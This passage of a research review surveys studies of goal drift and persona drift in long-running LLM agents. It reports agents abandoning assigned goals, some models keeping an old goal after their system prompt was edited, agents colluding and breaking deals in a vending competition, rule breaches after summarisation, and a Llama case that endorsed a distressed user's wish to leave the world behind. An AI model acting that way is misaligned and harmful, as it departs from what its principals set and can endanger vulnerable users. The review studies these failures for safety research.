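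A longer first phase puts more tokens between the goal and the current decision, and it also adds more examples of the agent buying polluting stocks. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was then much lower in almost every case and rose only slightly with length. In another test, in which no messages pressured the agent, they cleared the context but kept the portfolio, and drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase.

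These results suggest that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. The researchers tested this more directly by replacing the agent's replies and tool results in the first phase with a nonsense sentence. The agents drifted more as the context contained more nonsense. However, most correlations between this effect and the models' original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

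The repeated-token test is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause dilution, but it can't rule out dilution by competing text. A single token repeated thousands of times may attract little attention, whereas 64 quarters of trades contain plenty of material relevant to the next trade.

### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Most newer models resist the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with a clearer prompt and several models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their drift score for each quarter was the fraction of the budget in unsuitable stocks plus half the fraction left uninvested, so an agent that corrected its portfolio could return to zero. With profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at practically zero for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for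 comparison, drifted.

The newer models then spent 10 quarters continuing a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognized the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have produced more or less drift.

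In a second handover test, GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions for 32 quarters before it was supposed to switch to profit. The newer models replaced it 10 quarters after the switch was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within another 10 quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. They had evidently read the goal, so dilution can't fully explain their failure.

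Menon and colleagues also tested whether models could depart from their own earlier behavior. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude with reasoning in most cases. The new goal replaced the old one at the start of the context, but the rest of the context still showed the model pursuing profit for 15 quarters.

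Two other results make the findings less general. Some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini often failed to correct its portfolio after a handover when the prompt didn't state that the budget included existing holdings, but it consistently made the correction once the prompt was explicit. Handovers also had a much weaker effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift there after a handover under pressure. The researchers think recovery may have been easier because the task is simpler and mostly involves sorting a list.

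### Prohibitions and requirements

Models may lose some kinds of instruction sooner than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements to include something. An agent investigated a fault in a web service and, in its second turn, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and software checked the report against each rule. The study covered 12 models, but only four have results for individual rules. The table gives the percentage of reports that followed each rule for two of those four, with 30 trials at each point.

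| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit mark | 100 | 100 | 47 | 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 93 |
| No headers | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
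| Never use "however" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The data suggest that models tend to lose a prohibition when it goes against a strong habit, such as using bullet points in a report. Mistral Large 3 always included the required incident number but increasingly used bullet points, which the policy prohibited. The evidence for the general claim that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is weaker, because it depends heavily on this one rule. Most of the other prohibitions held up well, and Qwen 3.5 left out the required audit mark in most reports from the start. Nemotron fluctuated without a steady decline, and Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule at every length.

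Gamage attributes the decay mainly to attention dilution, but did not measure attention. The models may also have copied their earlier replies. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model another example to follow, whereas a reply without bullet points shows no sign of the rule. Once the model has used a bullet point, that reply becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

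Other trials added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, this lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73 to 50 percent. By turn 25, compliance was 20 percent with or without the extra text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions at least as long as the originals. These lowered compliance less, and Gamage estimates that the meaning of the cloud-tool text accounted for 62 percent of its effect on Gemini and all of its effect on Llama. Dilution could still explain this if text about relevant tools takes up more of the model's attention than neutral text does.

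Models may follow rules with more serious consequences more reliably than formatting rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. Violations appeared only after a summary, which often omitted the rule, had replaced the older text. However, the contexts were short, and the one test of context length used about 5,900 tokens.

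### What reminders can repair

In one study, repeating the instructions near the end of the context reduced drift by less than half, which suggests that distance from the instructions is not the main problem. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in conversations of 28 turns. Other models rated how strongly the symptoms appeared. Compared with no reminder, repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent.

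In a third method, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a short instruction about what to correct. This reduced drift by 87 percent. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, which limited what repetition could achieve, but the tailored instructions had the same limit. Their advantage suggests that a model benefits from information about how it has drifted, not just from a fresh copy of its instructions. The 87 percent may somewhat overstate the improvement, though, because the tailored instructions were based on the same ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift.

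### A simulated year of selling snacks

Agents can also fail on long tasks that have a single goal, unlike the trading simulation, which sets two goals against each other. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks are simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Menon and colleagues describe the benchmark as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

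Runs of that length exceed the context window, so when an agent makes a bad decision, it may have neglected information in its context, or the harness may already have removed that information. A decline in performance alone doesn't show which happened.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to this benchmark, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's page on it. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, has calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

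Newer results come from a version where several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition can lower prices and divide customers, so this figure isn't comparable with the $63,000.

Final balances are also a poor measure of drift. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, notes that they reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In the competition, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Its final balance would be the same whether it had lost track of the proposal or undercut the others on purpose.

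### Gradual, sudden and bounded drift

*Drift No More?* (2025), by Vardhan Dongre and others, found that drift leveled off in both artificial rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, rather than growing without limit, which would eventually make any long run unreliable. Reminders of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled. One measure was KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. It has no upper limit, so the leveling off wasn't just scores reaching the top of the scale.

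A simple model illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each turn adds a constant amount of drift c, while the instructions, which are still in the context, correct a fraction r of the existing drift:

d_(t+1) = (1 − r) d_t + c.

Drift then approaches c/r. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and drift that starts at zero reaches 0.34 after five turns and 0.45 after ten. A reminder that doubles r halves the limit to 0.25. If dilution kept weakening the instructions, r would fall over time and the limit would rise. A stable level therefore suggests that, over the lengths in these tests, dilution was weak or something else offset it, but an agent's run can be far longer.

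Bounded drift can still be dangerous when single actions matter. If an agent's chance of breaking a rule settles at 1 percent per step, the agent has a 99 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 500 steps.

A gradual decline in an average can also come from sudden changes in individual runs. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance at each turn of starting to ignore a rule, and then ignores it for the rest of the run. Average compliance falls smoothly, to 90 percent after one turn, 81 after two and 73 after three, even though each agent that stops complying does so abruptly. Gamage's results could include such changes, because each trial checked the final report at only one length. In Menon and colleagues' test with the edited prompt, the agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one, and rarely a mixture. The trading portfolios in the other tests could shift gradually,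 which gives an overseer some time to notice.

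## How the assistant's persona shifts in long sessions

The experiments on drift described so far gave a model a written instruction and checked whether the model kept following it. But much of an assistant's character isn't written in the context. Post-training gives the model a default persona, the character and manner it shows when nobody asks for another one. This persona is usually helpful, polite and reluctant to claim tastes or feelings. Ko and Geiping summarize an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training leaves this character underspecified, so the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If so, the model might fill in the rest differently after a thousand steps of debugging than in a fresh conversation.

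Two studies from 2026 tested whether the default persona persists, and their results seem to conflict on programming, the most common work for agents with long records.

### A direction computed from 275 roles

As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, where a behavioral trait often corresponds to a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, so anyone can record their activations.

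The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model checked whether each response really played the role. Averaging the activations of the accepted responses at the model's middle layer gave a vector for the role. The researchers then collected 1,200 responses to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference

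v = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors),

where the second average includes only responses that played the role fully. The position of a new response is the dot product of its average activation with v, and a higher value means a more assistant-like response.

One could compute such a difference for any set of roles, so the researchers needed other evidence that it means something. They found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without using the default responses, and in all three models it was similar to v. Analysts, reviewers and consultants were toward one end, characters such as bards and ghosts were toward the other, and the default assistant was almost at the analysts' end. Moving activations along v also changed behavior. When a system prompt told Qwen to be a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally answered that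 it was Qwen, a language model. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant's end, it answered that it was Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

The direction seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same role-playing responses through the pretrained version of Gemma, they found nearly the same main direction. A model that leaves the assistant persona is therefore probably moving toward characters it learned from web text and books.

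### How conversations moved along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations shift a model's persona by having leading models play users in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt, so any shift was away from their default persona.

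In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, made the stronger claim in its summary that coding "kept models firmly in Assistant territory throughout." In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well toward the other end of the axis. This shift can be harmful. In one case study, Llama began expressing attachment to a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers' remedy, activation capping, raises the activations' component along v to a set minimum at several layers whenever it falls below that minimum. When they replayed the conversation with capping, the model's response acknowledged the distress and suggested seeking help from other people.

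The change could be a gradual slide or a response to the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the model's next response. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, depending on the model, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant's end, while demands to describe their inner experience moved them away.

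The regression can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones. A user in a therapy-like conversation sends therapy-like messages throughout, so any one of them indicates what the rest were about. The low figure for movement is also weak evidence, because successive positions differ mostly by noise when the topic stays the same. Better evidence comes from a conversation in which Qwen started out playing an information broker and its position returned to the assistant's range after the user had asked for enough ordinary explanations.

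None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used reasoning. Even the longest conversations were very short compared with an agent's run.

### Questions put to a copy of the session

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sessions from real work. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions, 32 with the programming agent Claude Code and 25 with Codex. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most are software engineering, but eight are research or manuscript writing.

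Asking an agent about itself partway through a session would add the question and answer to its context and could affect everything afterwards. The researchers therefore copied the context at a chosen point, asked a model the question using that copy (a fork), and discarded the copy. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between simulated clients and a responder, uses separate calls for its test questions for the same reason. Forking also lets one model answer after reading a session that another model wrote.

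The main results come from asking the model five questions: what its favorite programming language is, whether it has ever debugged a really frustrating problem, what code it finds most beautiful, whether it tires of helping with bugs, and what it would redesign about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without seeing the preceding context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its answer about languages with "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do," it could score 3. Later in the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" and scored 0.

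A long context of any kind might change such answers, so the researchers also asked each question after filler, meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same division into turns. The drift gap is

Δ = (1/|P|) Σ_p (F_p − R_p).

P is the set of questions, F_p is the average score for question p after filler, and R_p is the average score after the real session. A positive Δ means the real session made the answers less assistant-like than filler did. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

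### Twenty-three models and one session

Ding and colleagues first compared 23 models from ten organizations on a single Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They tested nearly every model at 12 points in the session and averaged the results. The gap was at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale, in 17 of the models. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap.

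| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap can be near zero because a model gives assistant-like answers in both conditions, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or because its score is low in both, as with Claude Opus 4.1, where the session had little left to change. Ding and colleagues treat Opus 4.1 as a puzzling exception among Anthropic's models, but its low score after filler may explain much of the difference.

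On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France or the product of 7 and 8, 21 of 22 models did equally well after either text. Six models that drifted also gave nearly the same answers to questions such as "Are you a person?", with an average gap of only 0.09. These six had a gap of 0.63 on questions about their relationship with the user and their own nature, such as whether the model and the user were friends.

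All 23 models read a session that a Claude model had written. A GPT or Gemini model would also show a gap if it only picked up Claude's manner from the text, and it might behave differently after a session of its own. The researchers say they haven't tested how each model drifts in its own sessions. In their larger collection, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model. This suggests that which model wrote the session may matter, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

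The choice of session affects the gap less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was 0.63 on the main session, 0.37 on a manuscript-writing session and 0.62 on a session of only document work.

### The whole collection and the choice of judge

Ding and colleagues tested one newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the full set of 57 sessions. Its average gap was 0.165, or 5.5 percent of the scale, but this figure depends heavily on which model scores the answers. Across judges from five model families, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and the highest came from Sonnet 4.6, the judge used for the main results. The consensus of all five judges was 0.037, and that of the Sonnet and GPT judges was 0.025, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifts at all by this measure.

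The differences between models are more reliable than the average for Sonnet 5. On ten of the sessions, the main judge gave gaps of 0.62 for Haiku 4.5, 0.49 for GPT-5.5, 0.16 for Sonnet 5 and 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8, and every family of judges gave Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 larger gaps than the other two. The 23-model comparison is also more reliable. When GPT-5 rescored answers from 19 of those models at a late point in the session, its scores gave an average gap of 0.32, the same as Sonnet 4.6's scores. The researchers also counted features of the text, such as hedging phrases and stated preferences, and found a shift that matched the judge's scores.

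In September 2026 they added three new models, again on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, larger than any in the original comparison, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.01. Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge for these answers, but the gap for Opus 5 is more than four times the spread between the judges on Sonnet 5. Newer models don't seem to be converging on either a stable or an unstable persona.

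### Early onset, and no reset at compaction

In four of the five models measured, the gap appeared early in the session, which suggests that the persona did not wear away slowly. Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at closely spaced steps at the beginning of the main session. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 stayed near zero through step 1,500. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then shrank slightly.

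The flat curve is weaker evidence about the effect of length than it seems, because the standard test gave the model a window of roughly 30,000 characters, so it read little more text late in a session than fairly early on. The researchers repeated the test with untruncated sessions and found a change of only 0.01 from beginning to end. But the margin of error, from −0.17 to 0.18, is as large as Sonnet 5's average gap, so this test can't rule out some accumulation.

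Compaction, which summarizes older context, did not remove the drift. Across the 169 compactions in the collection, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. Ding and colleagues had decided to count any average change within 0.08 of zero as no meaningful effect. In the main session, though, they took each post-compaction snapshot about 100 steps after the compaction. Sonnet 4.6 had developed its gap within the first 25 steps of the session, so the snapshots could have missed a brief reset of the persona. Any such reset would have lasted for only a small part of the run.

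Two further controls tested which feature of the session causes the shift. In one, the researchers shuffled the session's text, and in the other they replaced it with an unrelated real session. Scores in both differed from the original by less than 0.02. The shift therefore doesn't depend on this particular history, and any real agent work seems to be enough to cause it. This matters for judging whether the shift is a failure or a reasonable inference from context.

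Meaningless text also affects the score. The real session lowered Sonnet 5's score by 0.684 compared with a conversation that had no earlier text, but by only 0.200 compared with placeholder text. If the two comparisons are otherwise alike, long placeholder text alone produces about 70 percent of the difference between a fresh chat and a long session. The drift gap excludes this effect by design, so it understates the change a user would notice.

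### What reminders change

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the drift by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens once before the question. Its first message states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. The second is a request for single-line commands without explanation, with an example. To check whether the content mattered, they also tried placebo exchanges of the same form about unrelated things. The table gives Sonnet 5's average scores on ten sessions.

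| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The 78-token reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, once before the session and once after | 2.99 |

Placebo exchanges, which were short and orderly but left out the reminder, raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62, so part of the improvement comes from the interruption itself. The reminder's content added another 0.75 to 1.01, depending on the placebo. Sonnet 5's score was still near the top of the scale about 100 messages after the reminder, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

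In the test, the model is asked which code it finds most beautiful after a reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences. A high score may only mean that the model followed a recent instruction, so these results don't show that the reminder restored the original persona. The reminder also raised Opus 4.1 from 0.93 to 2.77, far above its score after filler, so the model can't have been returning to an earlier state. Ding and colleagues call the reminder a generic way of increasing compliance. It worked somewhat better as a recent user message than in the system prompt (3.00 versus 2.57 for Sonnet 4.5).

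For personas that a developer assigns, the timing of reminders seems to matter less than their content. Leins and colleagues found that their simulated student drifted less when a monitor wrote tailored corrections. They also compared reminders sent at fixed points in the conversation with reminders sent only when ratings showed drift, and found no evidence that waiting for drift worked better. They cite earlier work in which models stayed in character when asked directly, but drifted in their unprompted behavior. If this is also true of the default assistant, direct questions like those about favorite languages could miss some of the drift.

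### Effects on the work itself

Ding and colleagues also looked for practical consequences, since a stated fondness for Python does no harm. In one test, they asked for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Four Claude models followed this format 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler, and their median replies were about 1.5 to 10 times as long. The models from other companies mostly kept to the format, although several also wrote much longer replies. When the required output was a single word or an exact piece of code, Sonnet 4.6 did equally well after real sessions and filler.

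The format failures and the personal answers don't always occur together. Opus 4.1 had no drift gap on the five questions, yet it followed the format 18 points less often. Both effects may come from the same session without one causing the other. On four harder formats, Sonnet 5 passed 82 percent of the time without a reminder, 90 percent with the reminder and 89 percent with a placebo about unit conversions, so restating the persona added almost nothing beyond the placebo's effect.

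When three models had to write the next tool call in the main session, their calls matched the recorded ones better after the session's actual text than after an unrelated session with a GPT model. The researchers attribute this benefit to information about the task, since the benefit almost disappeared when the next step was a different kind of task. Part of the benefit also depended on leaving out cases where a model produced no usable call.

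The five questions don't measure a model's values. Naming a favorite language doesn't mean a model has become more likely to deceive its user or ignore a safety rule. Ding and colleagues warn against using the drift gap to rank models by safety.

### Why the two studies differ on coding

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the assistant, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. Session length is unlikely to be the main difference, although Ding and colleagues present it as such because their sessions were much longer. Three of the four Claude models they measured drifted within 25 steps. The choice of models also explains little. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both studies, but Qwen 3 32B stayed in the assistant's range in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations and had an average gap of 0.469 in Ding and colleagues' sessions, with a positive gap in all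 57.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured the model at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions, which keep a model near the assistant's end. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about tastes and experiences. Qwen may well behave like the usual assistant while the user asks about code, yet answer a personal question differently because of the code it has just read. The personal questions alone can't explain the gap, since the models also answered them after filler. Qwen had also written its own side of Lu and colleagues' conversations, whereas in the donated sessions it read other models' work.

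The two measures may also capture different properties. After Qwen had read part of the main session, Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back toward the assistant's end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The activations returned as intended, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of rising. A stronger intervention might have changed the answers, because this test changed only one layer and Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several layers at once to get useful effects. A more direct comparison would record a model's activations throughout its own long agent run, both while it worked and when someone asked it a personal question.

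## Failure on unfamiliar input or correct inference from the context

There are two explanations of why models drift. On the failure account, an agent's record is so unlike the training text that the model predicts badly. On the inference account, the model predicts well because it infers from the record what kind of text it is continuing and what kind of author wrote it, and then writes what such an author would write next.

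Suppose an agent has failed at a repair ten times and then fails again. According to the failure account, few training documents contain ten failed repairs in a row, so the model learned little about how to continue. According to the inference account, the model accurately predicted that an author with ten failures would fail again. Training on more such records should help if the failure account is right, but could even do harm if the inference account is right, because the model would get better at predicting failure.

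### In-context learning as inference

The inference account comes from a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. Given the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the fact that a document usually has some hidden property throughout, such as being a short biography. They call this property a concept. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences, and it does the same with a prompt:

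p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to one concept. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same formula for single tokens, with a sum over hidden variables that can be anything from a task to a writing style. A Stanford AI Lab blog post points out that every part of a prompt, including its formatting, can be evidence about the concept. In an agent's record, this evidence would include the tool calls, the error messages and the tone of the agent's remarks.

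According to this theory, a model can make the right inference from an off-distribution input. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in the training text. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the odd jumps obscure. The proof applies to artificial documents produced by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, and assumes the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

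The training data also has to include the concept. Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text that followed five concepts. The models could learn from prompts based on those five concepts, but not from prompts based on new ones. Models trained on text with random transitions also failed to learn from prompts, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens. This failure is a problem for the argument that familiar short passages make a long record familiar.

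Later work disputes that models do Bayesian inference. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin flips and estimates the chance of heads. If it makes up 50 more flips and estimates again, the new estimate should on average equal the old one, because invented flips add no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held over short stretches of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

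This is a serious objection to the exact theory, but a weaker one to the inference account of drift. The test requires data whose order doesn't matter, and the order of events in an agent's record matters a great deal. A model could also draw rough conclusions about the author without doing exact Bayesian inference. Still, the result suggests that those conclusions are least reliable when the model has written much of the text itself, as an agent has.

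### Ten slips by an unknown author

A small calculation shows how such an inference could produce drift. Suppose the author of a record is either careful or careless, with prior odds of 99 to 1 for careful, and that a slip is twice as likely to come from a careless author. Each slip then doubles the odds of carelessness. After n slips,

P(careless) = 2^n / (2^n + 99).

The probability that the author is careless is 0.14 after 4 slips, 0.56 after 7 and 0.91 after 10. Slips that accumulate steadily can therefore change the conclusion fairly suddenly.

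This calculation leaves out the steps that went well, which are also evidence. Suppose the careful author slips in 5 percent of steps and the careless one in 10 percent. Each good step then multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The probability that the author is careless is 0.52 after seven slips in 10 steps, but only about 0.001 after seven slips in 140. So a longer record doesn't by itself lead the model to infer a worse author, and a long record of mostly good work should make it more confident that the author is careful.

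The inferred author's error rate also limits the harm. When the probability that the author is careless reaches 0.91, the chance that the next step is a slip is 9.6 percent, and it cannot exceed 10 percent. A real model's inference would cover many more kinds of author, some much worse.

### Testing the predictions

The two accounts suggest different results for several experiments. Neither is precise enough to predict exact results, so the table shows what each most naturally suggests.

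| Change | Failure account | Inference account |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the session with meaningless filler of equal length | At least as much drift, since filler is stranger | Much less drift, since filler contains little evidence about an author |
| Shuffle the session's content | More drift | Similar drift, if the manner of the text is what matters |
| Add a short reminder | Little effect on a long record | A large effect, if the reminder describes the author |
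| Use a more capable model | Less drift | As much drift or more, unless post-training prevents it |
| Train longer on long records | Less drift | Less drift only if the training rewards steady behavior |

The results with filler partly support both accounts. In the persona tests by Ding and colleagues, placeholder text alone apparently caused most of the shift in Claude Sonnet 5's answers. The failure account explains this shift better, since placeholder text has no author to imitate. But real sessions shifted the answers further in most models, even though they were presumably more familiar. Filler also caused less drift than real trades in the fund-manager simulation.

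Shuffling the session made almost no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was failing on unfamiliar input, because shuffled text is less familiar than the original. The result also suggests that the model was responding to the general style of agent work rather than to the order of events.

The short reminder had a large effect even though the long record remained as unfamiliar as before. This is only moderate evidence for the inference account, because the model may have followed the reminder as an instruction without inferring anything new about the author.

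The experiment with planted wrong sums best distinguishes the explanations, because it changed only the share of errors and kept length and format the same. More capable models apparently were no longer harmed by length but were still harmed by bad examples. Similarly, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed the tests with split instructions and found that stronger and weaker models lost about the same share of their scores. Capability predicts little about persona drift, since some of the newest models drift a great deal and others hardly at all.

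There is less evidence about the effect of more training on long records. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering withstood the planted errors, but if reinforcement learning was the reason, it helped by rewarding right answers, not by making histories that contain errors more familiar. A better test would vary only the amount of training on long records and measure drift.

### Opinions after debates and books

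Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied whether models' opinions change after they talk or read about a topic. They asked each model a question, had it complete a task, and then asked the question again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of a safety question or a moral dilemma. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. In the other two tasks, nobody tried to persuade the model, which either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure or researched the topic on the web. The questions for these two tasks were about political issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed.

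| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Models that answer partly at random would change some answers anyway, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the percentages. The models also date from 2025.

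Geng and colleagues also measured behavior, for example by giving a model a task in which each available tool implied a position on the issue. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choices in 40.0 percent of cases but its stated opinion in only 24.9 percent. In the persuasion task, stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while behavior kept changing up to the tenth. A check that only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in its behavior.

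The direction of the changes favors the inference account. Reading moved the models' stated opinions toward the politics of the text, which confusion from a long input would not explain. Conservative texts had larger effects, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and had more room to move toward conservative views. The effect of conservative texts also grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens.

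To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers masked the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. In a sample of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 percent of cases with the full text and in 83 to 90 percent with 10 to 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the text's overall framing, rather than specific information, causes the change. Masking shows that the most relevant sentences weren't necessary, but those sentences alone changed Grok 4's answers in 77 to 90 percent of cases, so they were nearly sufficient. A long text by one author may express the same outlook many times. For DeepSeek V3.1, masking 200 sentences lowered the rate from about 17 to 7 percent, a difference of only three answers across three texts and ten questions.

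Geng and colleagues think GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 changed less after reading because they are worse at learning from long contexts. If this is right, models that use long text better would drift more, as the inference account suggests. The numbers only weakly support their explanation, since DeepSeek's 12.2 percent is close to the figures for Gemini and GPT-5.

### Whether the inference is correct

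A model that changes its answer in response to a good argument may be doing what it should, but a model that makes more mistakes because it has already made some is not. Its inference can be correct as a prediction, since it is reasonable to expect a careless author of web text to stay careless. The inference still leads to the wrong action, because a user wants an assistant's eleventh attempt to be good even if the first ten were bad.

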